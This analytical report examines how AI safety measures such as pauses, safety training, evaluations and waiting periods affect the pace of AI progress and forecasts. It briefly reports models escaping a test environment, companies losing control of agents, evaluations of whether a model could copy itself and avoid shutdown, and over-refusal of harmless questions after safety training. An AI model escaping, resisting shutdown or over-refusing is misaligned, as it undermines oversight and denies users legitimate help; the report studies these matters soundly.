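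More staff moved in the autumn, when Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of capabilities engineers went to teams responsible for safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that the company was moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay.

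Anthropic reported these numbers itself. In a stock market filing quoted by Tech Trenches, it warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". This warning supports the general picture but doesn't confirm how many people moved or what they now do. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety during its summer pause.

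### Recruitment and resignations

Amodei claims that safety practices help Anthropic to recruit and then spread to its rivals. When candidates join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If Amodei is right, a company that accepts a small loss of speed could lead others to do the same, and the effect on the industry would be larger than the effect on the company.

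The claim is hard to check because Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but thinks it could mislead rivals. People who want to work at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may mention safety to please their new employer, and rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

Public events offer firmer evidence that practices spread, but they don't show that recruits spread them. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made the same commitment, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei had made Anthropic's promise in a widely read essay, so Altman was responding to public pressure as well as to any competition for staff. Mowshowitz finds that neither company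 has given evaluators the full access it promised.

Practices can also spread to Anthropic. The company began an investigation in July because OpenAI had disclosed that models had escaped from a test environment. The investigation found three incidents involving Claude. OpenAI's disclosure, rather than recruitment, led Anthropic to pause some of its work within weeks.

Resignations can also affect the pace of AI, though probably not through the lost labour, since losing one researcher barely changes what a company the size of Anthropic can do. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in September and warned publicly about the dangers of AI. Alberto credits Coxon with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream just before Amodei's essay. Resignations could also make companies less cautious over time, if the people most willing to argue for a pause are the ones who leave.

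### Whether a safety-minded company speeds up the race

Critics of Anthropic argue that its reputation for safety helps to accelerate AI progress. They say the reputation attracts talented staff, customers and investors, which makes the company a stronger competitor and forces rivals to move faster to keep up. On this view, a pause of a few weeks slows progress much less than competition from Anthropic has sped it up.

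thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of Anthropic's actions that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin used to support this view. The company has made deals for $500 billion of compute, set up a team to design its own chips and spent heavily on using AI to speed up its research. Calvin also objected to a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which treats staying ahead as a condition for safety.

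Amodei answered by listing costly choices, including the delay to Mythos, strict filters against biological misuse, support for export controls and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He also admitted that there is "a real tension", because a leading company has more influence over others but also accelerates the field by being ahead. He added that a company that is behind can still influence its rivals.

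Mowshowitz thinks this admission weakens the case for leading. If Anthropic can promote good practices from second place, it could avoid some of the acceleration and keep part of the benefit. He also doubts that the practices are good enough to justify the race. His objection is weaker if an industry leader's example matters far more than a follower's, but Amodei has given no measurements of either.

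The disagreement depends mainly on where Anthropic's resources would have gone otherwise. If its researchers and investors would have joined OpenAI or Google, the company has mostly moved resources between competitors. If many of them would have stayed out of frontier AI because they considered it too dangerous, it has added resources to frontier AI development. The number of serious competitors also matters. OpenAI might have felt able to pause for longer if it had been further ahead of the next company.

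Both lists are also incomplete evidence about speed. Chip deals and research spending clearly increase the inputs to AI development. A filter against biological misuse reduces harm but probably has little effect on the pace of progress, and refusing Chinese customers costs Anthropic revenue that would be small next to its spending on compute. Of the choices on Amodei's list, the Mythos delay most clearly gave rivals time to catch up, although Anthropic could continue its research while it held the model back.

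### Safety promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It did so in a rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how its precautions increase with the capability of its models. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old version had already allowed the company to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

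A 2025 update to OpenAI's safety framework lets the company relax its safety requirements if a competitor does without them. Rodriguez (2026) sees this clause as a sign that companies can't be expected to slow down alone.

Such clauses could let the least cautious company set the standard for everyone. Suppose three companies each spend six weeks on safety tests before a release. If one cuts its tests to a week, a second may do the same under its own policy, and the third, now with two faster rivals, may follow. The delay across the industry would then fall from six weeks to one.

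In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both moved more slowly than their policies allowed. After dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments in April and paused some of its reinforcement learning in the summer. OpenAI tightened its security requirements in August even though it was preparing a major release. Companies evidently do pause without a binding promise, at least when they have just lost control of their own agents and the pause lasts only weeks.

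These pauses caused limited delay. OpenAI's two halts add up to 25 days, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing the leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart. Even if each halt had stopped all progress at OpenAI, it would have lost less than a third of a three-month lead. A six-month pause would have erased that lead and put OpenAI behind, so the behaviour of companies in 2026 is a poor guide to what they would do if safety required a long pause.

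Rodriguez expects the pressure to grow as AI takes over research, because a rival that works through a one-month pause could then gain several months' worth of progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has already doubled, which would mean that two weeks now produce about as much progress as four did before.

Secrecy makes it harder for companies to slow down together. Carlsmith argues that rivals may each prefer to go slowly if the other does too, but this requires each to know what the other is doing. OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it was over, and Anthropic described its April freeze at the end of August, so competitors could not have matched either pause in time. Anthropic now supports industry-wide pacing that outsiders can verify, which it distinguishes from decisions a company makes alone.

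## Experiments on safety training and evaluations

Moving engineers to safety work takes effort away from a company's other research. Training a model to behave more safely can also make it less capable, which is the most literal form of the alignment tax. This loss is easier to measure than the effect of a pause, because researchers can test the same model before and after training.

### Measurements of the alignment tax

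Lin and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive study of the alignment tax, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Model merging, which combines the parameters of several versions of a model, reduced this loss the most but didn't eliminate it.

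In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found much larger losses in reasoning models. They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions. In one version, the examples came from the SafeChain dataset and contained long reasoning. In the other, they came from DirectRefusal and contained a short, fixed line of reasoning followed by a refusal. The table gives average scores on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

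| Stage | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After further training on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal made the reasoning model very safe but lowered its score by more than reasoning training had raised it, so it ended up weaker than the ordinary model it was built from. Safety training with SafeChain lowered the score by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

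How much safety training reduced reasoning ability also varied between models. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other models, using only a graduate-level science test to measure reasoning. DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered one model's score by one point and the other's by eight, and the model that lost eight points didn't become any safer.

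The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so almost the only drawback was the model's lost ability. Some of that loss probably occurred because the method was crude. The model trained on the same 1,000 safety examples five times, with no mathematics or science mixed in to preserve its other skills. Huang and colleagues describe their procedure as a simplified version of how companies build reasoning models.

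### Methods that reduce the loss

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the damage came from the style of the safety examples. Researchers usually take these examples from another model or from people, so the model in training also learns to imitate unfamiliar writing. To test this, they had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rewrite the examples in its own words, and then trained it on the rewritten versions.

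Training on three sets of ordinary safety examples lowered the model's average reasoning score from 57.8 percent to between 18.5 and 40.7 percent. With the rewritten examples, the score fell to between 42.3 and 48.7 percent, a loss of at least nine points, and the model stayed almost as safe. The model lost more reasoning ability when the training data differed more from its own writing. Ten examples were enough to make it refuse harmful requests effectively, which suggests that it could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

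In November 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reported almost no loss. They define the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score, or zero if the score doesn't drop:

safety tax = max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after)

Their method trains a model on safety and reasoning tasks together. At each step, it calculates which small change to the model's parameters would most improve safety, written s, and which would most improve reasoning, written r. If the two changes conflict, meaning that their dot product s·r is negative, the method removes the part of s that works against r:

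corrected s = s − (s·r / |r|²) × r

The corrected change still improves safety but, for a small enough step, no longer harms reasoning. Real steps aren't infinitely small, so some harm to reasoning can still build up. The protection also depends on the reasoning tasks used in training, and skills those tasks don't exercise may still suffer.

| Model size (parameters) | Average score before | Average score after |
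|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 47.39 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 64.82 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 73.84 |
| 671 billion (one knowledge test only) | 86.63 | 85.29 |

The two gains are too small to show that safety training improves reasoning. Each average covers five tests, one of which is a mathematics competition with only 30 questions. The 14-billion-parameter model answered one more of these questions correctly after training, and without that answer its average would have fallen slightly (calculated from the published scores). It is better supported that large improvements in safety came with changes of less than two points in the average scores.

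A safer model may also refuse harmless requests, which makes it less useful even if its mathematics is as good as before. Reasoning tests don't measure this part of the safety tax. Sun and colleagues tested it with harmless questions, many of them worded to look dangerous. The original model refused about 5 percent of the questions. After safety training it refused 48 percent, or 22 percent when the training included examples of harmless requests.

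Some methods intervene while the model is answering, without changing its parameters. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) found that steering the first steps of a model's reasoning to make it safer kept its accuracy on a visual mathematics test about the same. Cutting the reasoning short for the same purpose reduced accuracy by 15 percent on one model and 17.6 percent on another.

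### From a weaker model to slower progress

Test scores don't convert directly into time, but the recent rate of progress allows an estimate. Frontier models' ECI scores have been rising by 14 points a year, so if safety training lowers a model's score by one point, the model is about 26 days behind where it would have been (365 ÷ 14). If every later model also loses one point, the delay stays at 26 days. Progress slows only if the loss grows from one generation to the next.

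Safety training that makes a model less capable might not slow a company's own research at all, because the company can keep the earlier version for its researchers. In that case, only the models available to the public are less capable. The company can also spend more on training to recover the lost ability, which a test of a single model before and after safety training will not detect. In these experiments, researchers added safety training to finished models, but a company that plans for safety from the start can mix it with other training and look for the combination that reduces ability least.

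Safety training can also speed up the field by making models easier to sell. This possibility is at the centre of a long dispute about RLHF.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce answers the second one rates highly. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, began working on the method at OpenAI in 2017. He saw it as a first step towards harder techniques, in which AI systems would help people judge work they couldn't evaluate alone. His team finished its first project on language models in 2019. OpenAI later built the method into its products, including ChatGPT, and it became a standard part of training commercial assistants.

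Some safety researchers concluded that Christiano's work on RLHF had brought dangerous AI closer. He replied in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He thought other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable, and he expected safety researchers to contribute only a small part of total progress, since they are few and aren't trying to speed it up. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, because people would have underestimated what models could do and then invested more suddenly once they found out.

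Christiano's "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum where the essay appeared, thought the effect was much larger. He credited RLHF with most of the success of ChatGPT, which had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

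Christiano and Habryka came closer to agreeing once Habryka explained that he was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of total AI investment, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2 to 5 percent. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at advanced AI than most investment and that the race might have a large effect of its own.

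The available comparisons don't show how much of this was due to RLHF. OpenAI trained an earlier model, text-davinci-002, on answers that reviewers rated highly, and used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano saw only modest differences between the two, but OpenAI may have changed other things too. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved aggressively towards users. An outside commentator had guessed that it was built without RLHF. Christiano answered that Microsoft seemed to have trained it badly even by the standards of simpler methods.

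Another critic used Christiano's own argument against him, saying that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had no benefit, and if they wouldn't have, it sped up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner has effects even if it was bound to happen. That is a fair defence of the benefits, but it applies equally to the harm. Developing RLHF earlier let safety researchers start on the next problem sooner, and it may also have given companies a better product sooner.

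A drop in benchmark scores after safety training may indicate little about how the training affects the pace of capability progress. Lin and colleagues found that RLHF made models worse at several tasks, yet companies adopted it because customers preferred the resulting models.

### Whether safety scores track general capability

If making models more capable also raises their scores on safety tests, a company can report progress on safety without doing any separate safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often capability and safety scores rise together. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, using the single dimension along which the models differed most. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking.

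| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
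| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

For comparison, the average correlation between the capability benchmarks was 67.5 percent. By that standard, the first four safety benchmarks are hard to distinguish from capability tests. A company required to improve its score on one of them could do so by training a larger model, so the requirement might encourage the scaling that other safety measures are meant to slow.

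The negative correlations mean that more capable models behaved worse. Improving those scores takes separate work, which uses staff and compute. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability while scores on tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against assuming this without measuring. They also found that models which are better at most things tend to do better on the truthfulness test, but this doesn't show that research on truthfulness speeds up AI progress.

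Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models and found that whether a benchmark measures safety or general capability can depend on the scoring rule. One benchmark asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Models' accuracy across safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a test of general knowledge, but their accuracy on the safe records alone had a correlation of 0.16. Under the benchmark's official scoring rule, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

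Small samples also produced misleading patterns. Two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but only 0.02 across 18 models.

Other recent studies find that more capable models don't reliably behave more safely. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight agents that operate phones. Agents that did better at ordinary tasks were much more likely to take a relevant action in a risky situation (correlation 0.91), but hardly more likely to choose a safe one (0.24). A weak agent can therefore look safe because it fails to act. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights, compared 15 models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on safety. If this pattern holds, companies can't rely on capability progress to make their models safe and will have to keep funding safety work separately.

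### How evaluations affect the pace

Testing can either delay releases or slow progress itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a company finishes a model every 13 weeks and tests each one for three weeks. If researchers can work on the next model during testing, every release comes three weeks late but the company progresses as fast as before. If nobody may build on a model until it passes, each generation takes 16 weeks instead of 13, and the company completes 19 percent fewer generations a year. Testing can also require a lot of compute, as OpenAI's summer tests of Astra did.

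Evaluators can also speed up progress by finding better ways to use a model. To learn whether a model is dangerous, they need to know the most it can do, so they try to draw out abilities that a simple test would miss, which researchers call elicitation. The talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* describes an early example, in which evaluators wrote a small amount of code that turned a language model into an agent able to run programs. They then tested whether it could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If the evaluators publish such code, developers can use it to build more useful agents without training a new model.

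A good benchmark can also become a training target. Many benchmarks have answers that a computer can check, so developers can write similar tasks and use them for reinforcement learning, as Sun and colleagues did with mathematics and coding problems. Scores may rise because the model has become either more capable in general or better at that kind of task.

### Whether to publish what models can do

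Some safety policies need evaluations to work. Under an if-then commitment, a company promises to take certain precautions if its models reach a certain level of ability. If tests underestimate a model's ability, the company will take those precautions too late. Sixteen companies signed commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, argues that if-then commitments depend on accurate evaluations and that evaluations are not on track to play this role.

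Publishing evaluation results could also attract investors and show researchers what to improve. Christiano nevertheless argued in 2023 for sharing much more information about what models can do. He guessed that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress. He wrote that the people trying hardest to speed up AI already work with the models and know their abilities, so published results mostly inform governments and the public. His organisation ran the evaluation team that later became METR, so he was defending work he had supported.

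Part of his argument depends on when time is most valuable. He guessed that improving AI agents enough to speed up progress by one day now would slow it by half a day later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He also thought that a day is worth about twice as much to safety researchers once AI is very powerful. On those figures, the loss and the gain cancel out (1 = 0.5 × 2). But he considered anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible for the later slowdown, so the acceleration could be anything from a pure loss to a trade in which the later gain is worth almost twice the loss.

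While considering whether to fund better measurements of language models that year, Open Philanthropy asked 47 senior people in AI safety whether this would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way and one leaned negative, even though the official who ran the survey had told them she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner. A reader objected that an independent body should have run the survey, because many people in the field depend on Open Philanthropy's money and their answers were not anonymous.

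Nate Soares, one of the respondents who had no firm view, worried that evaluations would give a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for responding when they revealed a dangerous ability. If he is right, published results could speed up investment without leading to any restriction. Another critic feared that companies would compete for the highest score on tests of dangerous abilities. He suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model.

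Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about agents. Christiano thought that better agents could improve safety, because agents built from language models work in steps that people can read and check. Habryka expected companies to train agents directly on long tasks instead, which would make their reasoning harder to follow. Companies now use reinforcement learning heavily, which fits Habryka's prediction better but doesn't show how readable the agents' reasoning still is. Christiano's case for informing governments doesn't depend on who is right, since hard-to-read agents would give governments even more reason to want test results.

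## How published forecasts treat safety measures

Evaluation results also change forecasts of when AI will reach particular milestones. After METR published its findings about Anthropic in November 2026, several forecasters moved their dates years earlier. Anyone estimating what a pause would achieve has to start from such forecasts and needs to know whether they already account for a slowdown.

### Dates that assume no slowdown

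The AI Futures Project forecasts when milestones would arrive if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explicitly adopted this condition in August and acknowledged that earlier forecasts were unclear about it. The group's supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed they did not. The August dates may therefore be based on a slightly different assumption from the older ones.

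The table gives each author's August forecast for the Automated Coder, the AI that fully automates software engineering.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The condition excludes government restrictions, so the late dates in the last column reflect doubts about the technology and the model, not an expectation that anyone will slow AI down.

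Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that SAR, which fully automates AI research, would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". It gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland's own median for SAR had previously been around 2030. It changed mainly because of METR's report, from which the group inferred that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November.

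The group used several methods to date SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of automation levels at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
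| Extrapolation of staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The February date is the least convincing because it comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the model. When the group also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later. The five methods share much of their evidence, most of it from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker support than agreement among five independent estimates would be.

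AI Futures Project's assessments changed considerably within a year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at roughly 65 percent of the pace in the scenario *AI 2027*. In August, the estimate was 70 to 90 percent. By November, the group calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

Other forecasters also moved their dates, though some moved them less. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, now thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely to "become possible" in 2027 than in 2028, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027*. His forecast leaves open whether companies would choose to pursue it. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 a little below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. He adds that the dates move later if companies or governments agree to limit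 progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that many premises behind the most alarming forecasts remain hotly contested.

### Dates that include the chance of a slowdown

About 1,700 forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people make and score forecasts, have estimated when "the first weakly general AI system" will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". In June 2026, their estimate was 30 May 2028. The question doesn't assume any particular policy, so a forecaster who thinks governments may restrict AI should give a later date. A copy of the question's page on Longterm Wiki lists export controls and permit delays among the key factors.

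The Metaculus date also depends on when a system is "publicly announced". If a rule made a company hold back such a system for 60 days, the date would move later even though the company's research had not slowed. The AI Futures Project's SAR milestone depends on what a company has internally, so the same rule might barely affect it.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions. The survey used a different kind of condition, based on what AI can do. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, estimated, for example, how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers on various R&D tasks by 2027. Unless participants set policy aside, their answers also included the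 chance that governments would respond to such a result with restrictions.

### Counting a slowdown twice

An unconditional forecast is an average over futures with and without a restriction:

expected date = date without a restriction + chance of a restriction × delay it causes

Suppose that a milestone would arrive in 24 months without a restriction, and that there is a 40 percent chance of one that delays it by 12 months. The unconditional forecast is 28.8 months. An analyst who wants to know what happens if the restriction comes into force might add 12 months to that forecast and get 40.8. The right answer is 36, because the forecast already contained 4.8 months of the delay. (The numbers are invented.)

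Leaving a restriction out of a forecast causes little error when the restriction is unlikely. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to limit advanced AI before 2030 at 5 percent. If such a treaty delayed a milestone by five years, including it in the forecast would move the expected date back by only three months (5 percent of five years). Milder measures are much more likely, and some are already in force.

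Those existing measures can also lead forecasters to count a slowdown twice in a less obvious way. Anthropic's April freeze and summer pause both fell within the year that METR studied, so a trend fitted to that year already includes any slowdown they caused. A forecaster who extends the trend and then subtracts for similar pauses in 2027 counts their effect again. Only interruptions beyond the 2026 rate justify a further adjustment.

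A forecast that assumes no restrictions can still assume that inputs will grow more slowly than in the past. Epoch AI calculated that a trillion-dollar computing cluster, expected around 2030 on past trends, would be delayed to about 2035 because large data centres and chip factories take so long to build. A cap that stopped a company from buying such a cluster in 2031 wouldn't slow its AI progress that year if it couldn't have bought one anyway.

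### Comparing futures with and without restrictions

A few published forecasting questions are directly about a restriction. On Metaculus, 12 people forecast when AI would be able to develop AI software, depending on whether the United States restricted compute before 2026. They forecast 13 July 2028 if it did and 10 April 2027 if it didn't. The United States imposed no such restriction, so Metaculus annulled the forecast that assumed one, and it can't be scored.

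The two dates are 15 months apart, but the forecasters didn't necessarily think a restriction would delay AI by that long. Governments are more likely to restrict AI when it is advancing quickly, so the futures with a restriction may also be ones where AI was already advancing faster.

This can be misleading. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a restriction always causes a six-month delay.

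| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival without a restriction | 24 months | 72 months |
| Arrival with a restriction | 30 months | 78 months |
| Chance of a restriction | 60% | 20% |

Three-quarters of the futures with a restriction have fast progress, so AI arrives after 42 months on average (0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 78). Only a third of the futures without a restriction have fast progress, and AI arrives after 56 months on average. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but comparing them suggests that a restriction brings AI forward by 14 months, when it delays AI by six months.

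Events in 2026 suggest that restrictions become more likely when progress is fast. OpenAI restricted Astra after finding evidence of its hacking abilities. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold Anthropic has set for itself, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have stronger protections against theft and closer monitoring by then. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause.

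If this kind of selection affected the Metaculus forecasts, the 12 forecasters expected a restriction to delay AI by more than 15 months. But selection can also make the gap exaggerate the effect of a restriction. For example, a war over Taiwan might lead the US to restrict compute and also cut off the supply of chips. Slow progress also gives governments more time to pass a restriction, which matters if a question counts any restriction that comes before the milestone.

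In 2023, Metaculus ran a workshop with forecasters and policy specialists that collected some of the information needed to separate these effects. Many of its questions asked how likely responses such as compute restrictions would be after a warning shot (an alarming incident short of catastrophe). Others asked how likely drastic developments such as recursive self-improvement would be with and without a given policy. A forecaster with both sets of answers could compare futures with the same warning signs but different policies. A simpler approach is to describe the state of AI on the day the restriction starts and ask for two dates from that starting point.

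### A 60-day requirement applied in three places

The effect of a 60-day rule can depend heavily on where a company has to wait. In each version below, the milestone is SAR inside a leading US company. Without the rule, SAR arrives at the end of 2027, in line with the November forecasts. Those forecasts assume no substantial slowdown, so adding the rule's delay to them doesn't count it twice. The rule starts on 1 January 2027 and covers all the leading US companies but no Chinese ones. The growth rates and the elasticity for experiment compute (0.4) come from the earlier worked example.

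If the rule applies before public release, researchers keep using the new model, so at first the rule doesn't reduce any research input. It can slow research only by delaying revenue that would have paid for chips. Epoch estimates a wait of about half a year for large chip purchases and one to two years for a new data centre, so little of the lost revenue would affect compute before the end of 2027. If the company had 5 percent less compute in the second half of the year, SAR would come about eight days late. If investors covered the shortfall, SAR wouldn't be delayed. Rivals would get the model's outputs later, so the company's lead would probably hold or grow.

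The public would wait up to 60 days longer for the new system, but perhaps no longer than it does now, since US companies already seem to hold back their best models for around two months.

**Before internal research use.** The company loses its newest AI help. Suppose that such help raises the pace of progress 1.7-fold over 2027. Help that is 60 days out of date then makes research about 8 percent slower. Slower research also delays the next model, and with this feedback included, SAR comes about 31 days late. If AI help instead raises the pace threefold over the year, research is about 17 percent slower and the delay is about 62 days. (These figures come from a simple model in which the pace rises in a straight line with capability.)

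The company could shift chips to safety work that the rule exempts, or improve its models in steps too small for the rule to cover. If this avoided half the loss, the lower estimate would fall to about 15 days. Chinese companies would keep working, so the lead over them would shrink by up to two months, minus any time they lost because they had weaker American models to copy.

Lifland's median of about two months matches the upper end of this range, although the simple model was built to reflect the same mechanism.

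**Halting one training run** means that the company postpones pretraining of one model by 60 days and continues everything else. Training compute counts one for one towards effective compute, but the company loses only the training that it can't make up later. If training had used a tenth of its R&D compute and it moves the idle chips to experiments, the extra experiments bring SAR forward by about a day. Scaling up Lifland's projection for a six-week postponement gives a total delay of about three or four days. The company also can't use the postponed model for research. If that model would have raised the pace by the percentages above, going without it for 60 days causes a delay of five to ten days.

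The halt matters most if it delays the run that would have produced SAR. Suppose that run normally takes 90 days but starts 60 days late. Growth in chips and methods over those 60 days makes it about 1.6 times as fast, so it takes 56 days and finishes 26 days late. Followers gain very little time in most of these cases.

| Where the company must wait | Input affected | Estimated delay to SAR | Proportional answer |
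|---|---|---|---|
| Before public release | Revenue, and later compute | 0 to 8 days | 60 days |
| Before internal research use | Help from AI | 15 to 62 days | 60 days |
| Before one pretraining run | Training compute | 3 to 26 days | 60 days |

(Arithmetic from the assumptions above.)

Most of these assumptions are judgements, including the date of SAR without the rule, the 5 percent loss of compute, the 1.7- to threefold effect of AI help, the share of the loss a company could avoid and the length of the training run. The elasticity of 0.4 is an expert guess. The growth rates are based on more data, but effective compute may now be growing faster, which would shorten the delays from the release and training rules. The ranges cover only doubt about these assumptions, and adding doubt about the equations would widen them.

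As in Lifland's projections, the proportional answer comes closest for internal research use and would be too low for milestones beyond SAR.

### Observations that would test these forecasts

The arrival date of SAR would be a poor test, because forecasts of it shift by far more than 60 days for unrelated reasons. Capability scores are also too noisy to show a slowdown of 8 to 17 percent.

Researchers could test the forecast's assumptions separately. The estimate for internal use implies that a model 60 days newer raises the pace of research by about 9 to 20 percent. To test this, a company could randomly assign the newer model to some teams and the older one to others. The forecast delay would be far too long if all the teams progressed equally fast, and far too short if those with the newer model progressed twice as fast. Anthropic's 14-day experiment, in which safety teams may use a new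 model while capability teams wait, offers a rougher comparison because the two groups do different work. The effect of two weeks of model improvement may also be too small to measure.

The company's chip orders would show whether the release rule had reduced its compute by delaying revenue. The training halt should delay the postponed model, but the models after it should arrive close to their original dates. If those later models were also each 60 days late, the proportional answer would be right and the catch-up assumed here would be wrong.

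The underlying forecasts also need to be tested. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticises Anthropic for not making predictions that people could check before the final date. The AI Futures Project's simplest model allows such checks. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made programmers twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months. On those figures, AI should make programmers three times as fast in January 2027, five times as fast in June, and 20 times as fast, his threshold for the Automated Coder, in May 2028.

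Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the length of real research tasks at OpenAI that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. If this continued through 2027, AI would contribute less to research, and a waiting period would sacrifice less progress than estimated above. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail, so his findings and METR's may both be accurate for the companies they cover.

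The forecasters would also need to define a "substantial deliberate slowdown" before one happens. If SAR hasn't arrived by the end of 2027 and companies have followed short waiting periods throughout the year, critics could call the forecast wrong, while its defenders could reply that it assumed no such slowdown. Setting a threshold in advance, such as any measure expected to delay SAR by more than a month, would prevent that argument.
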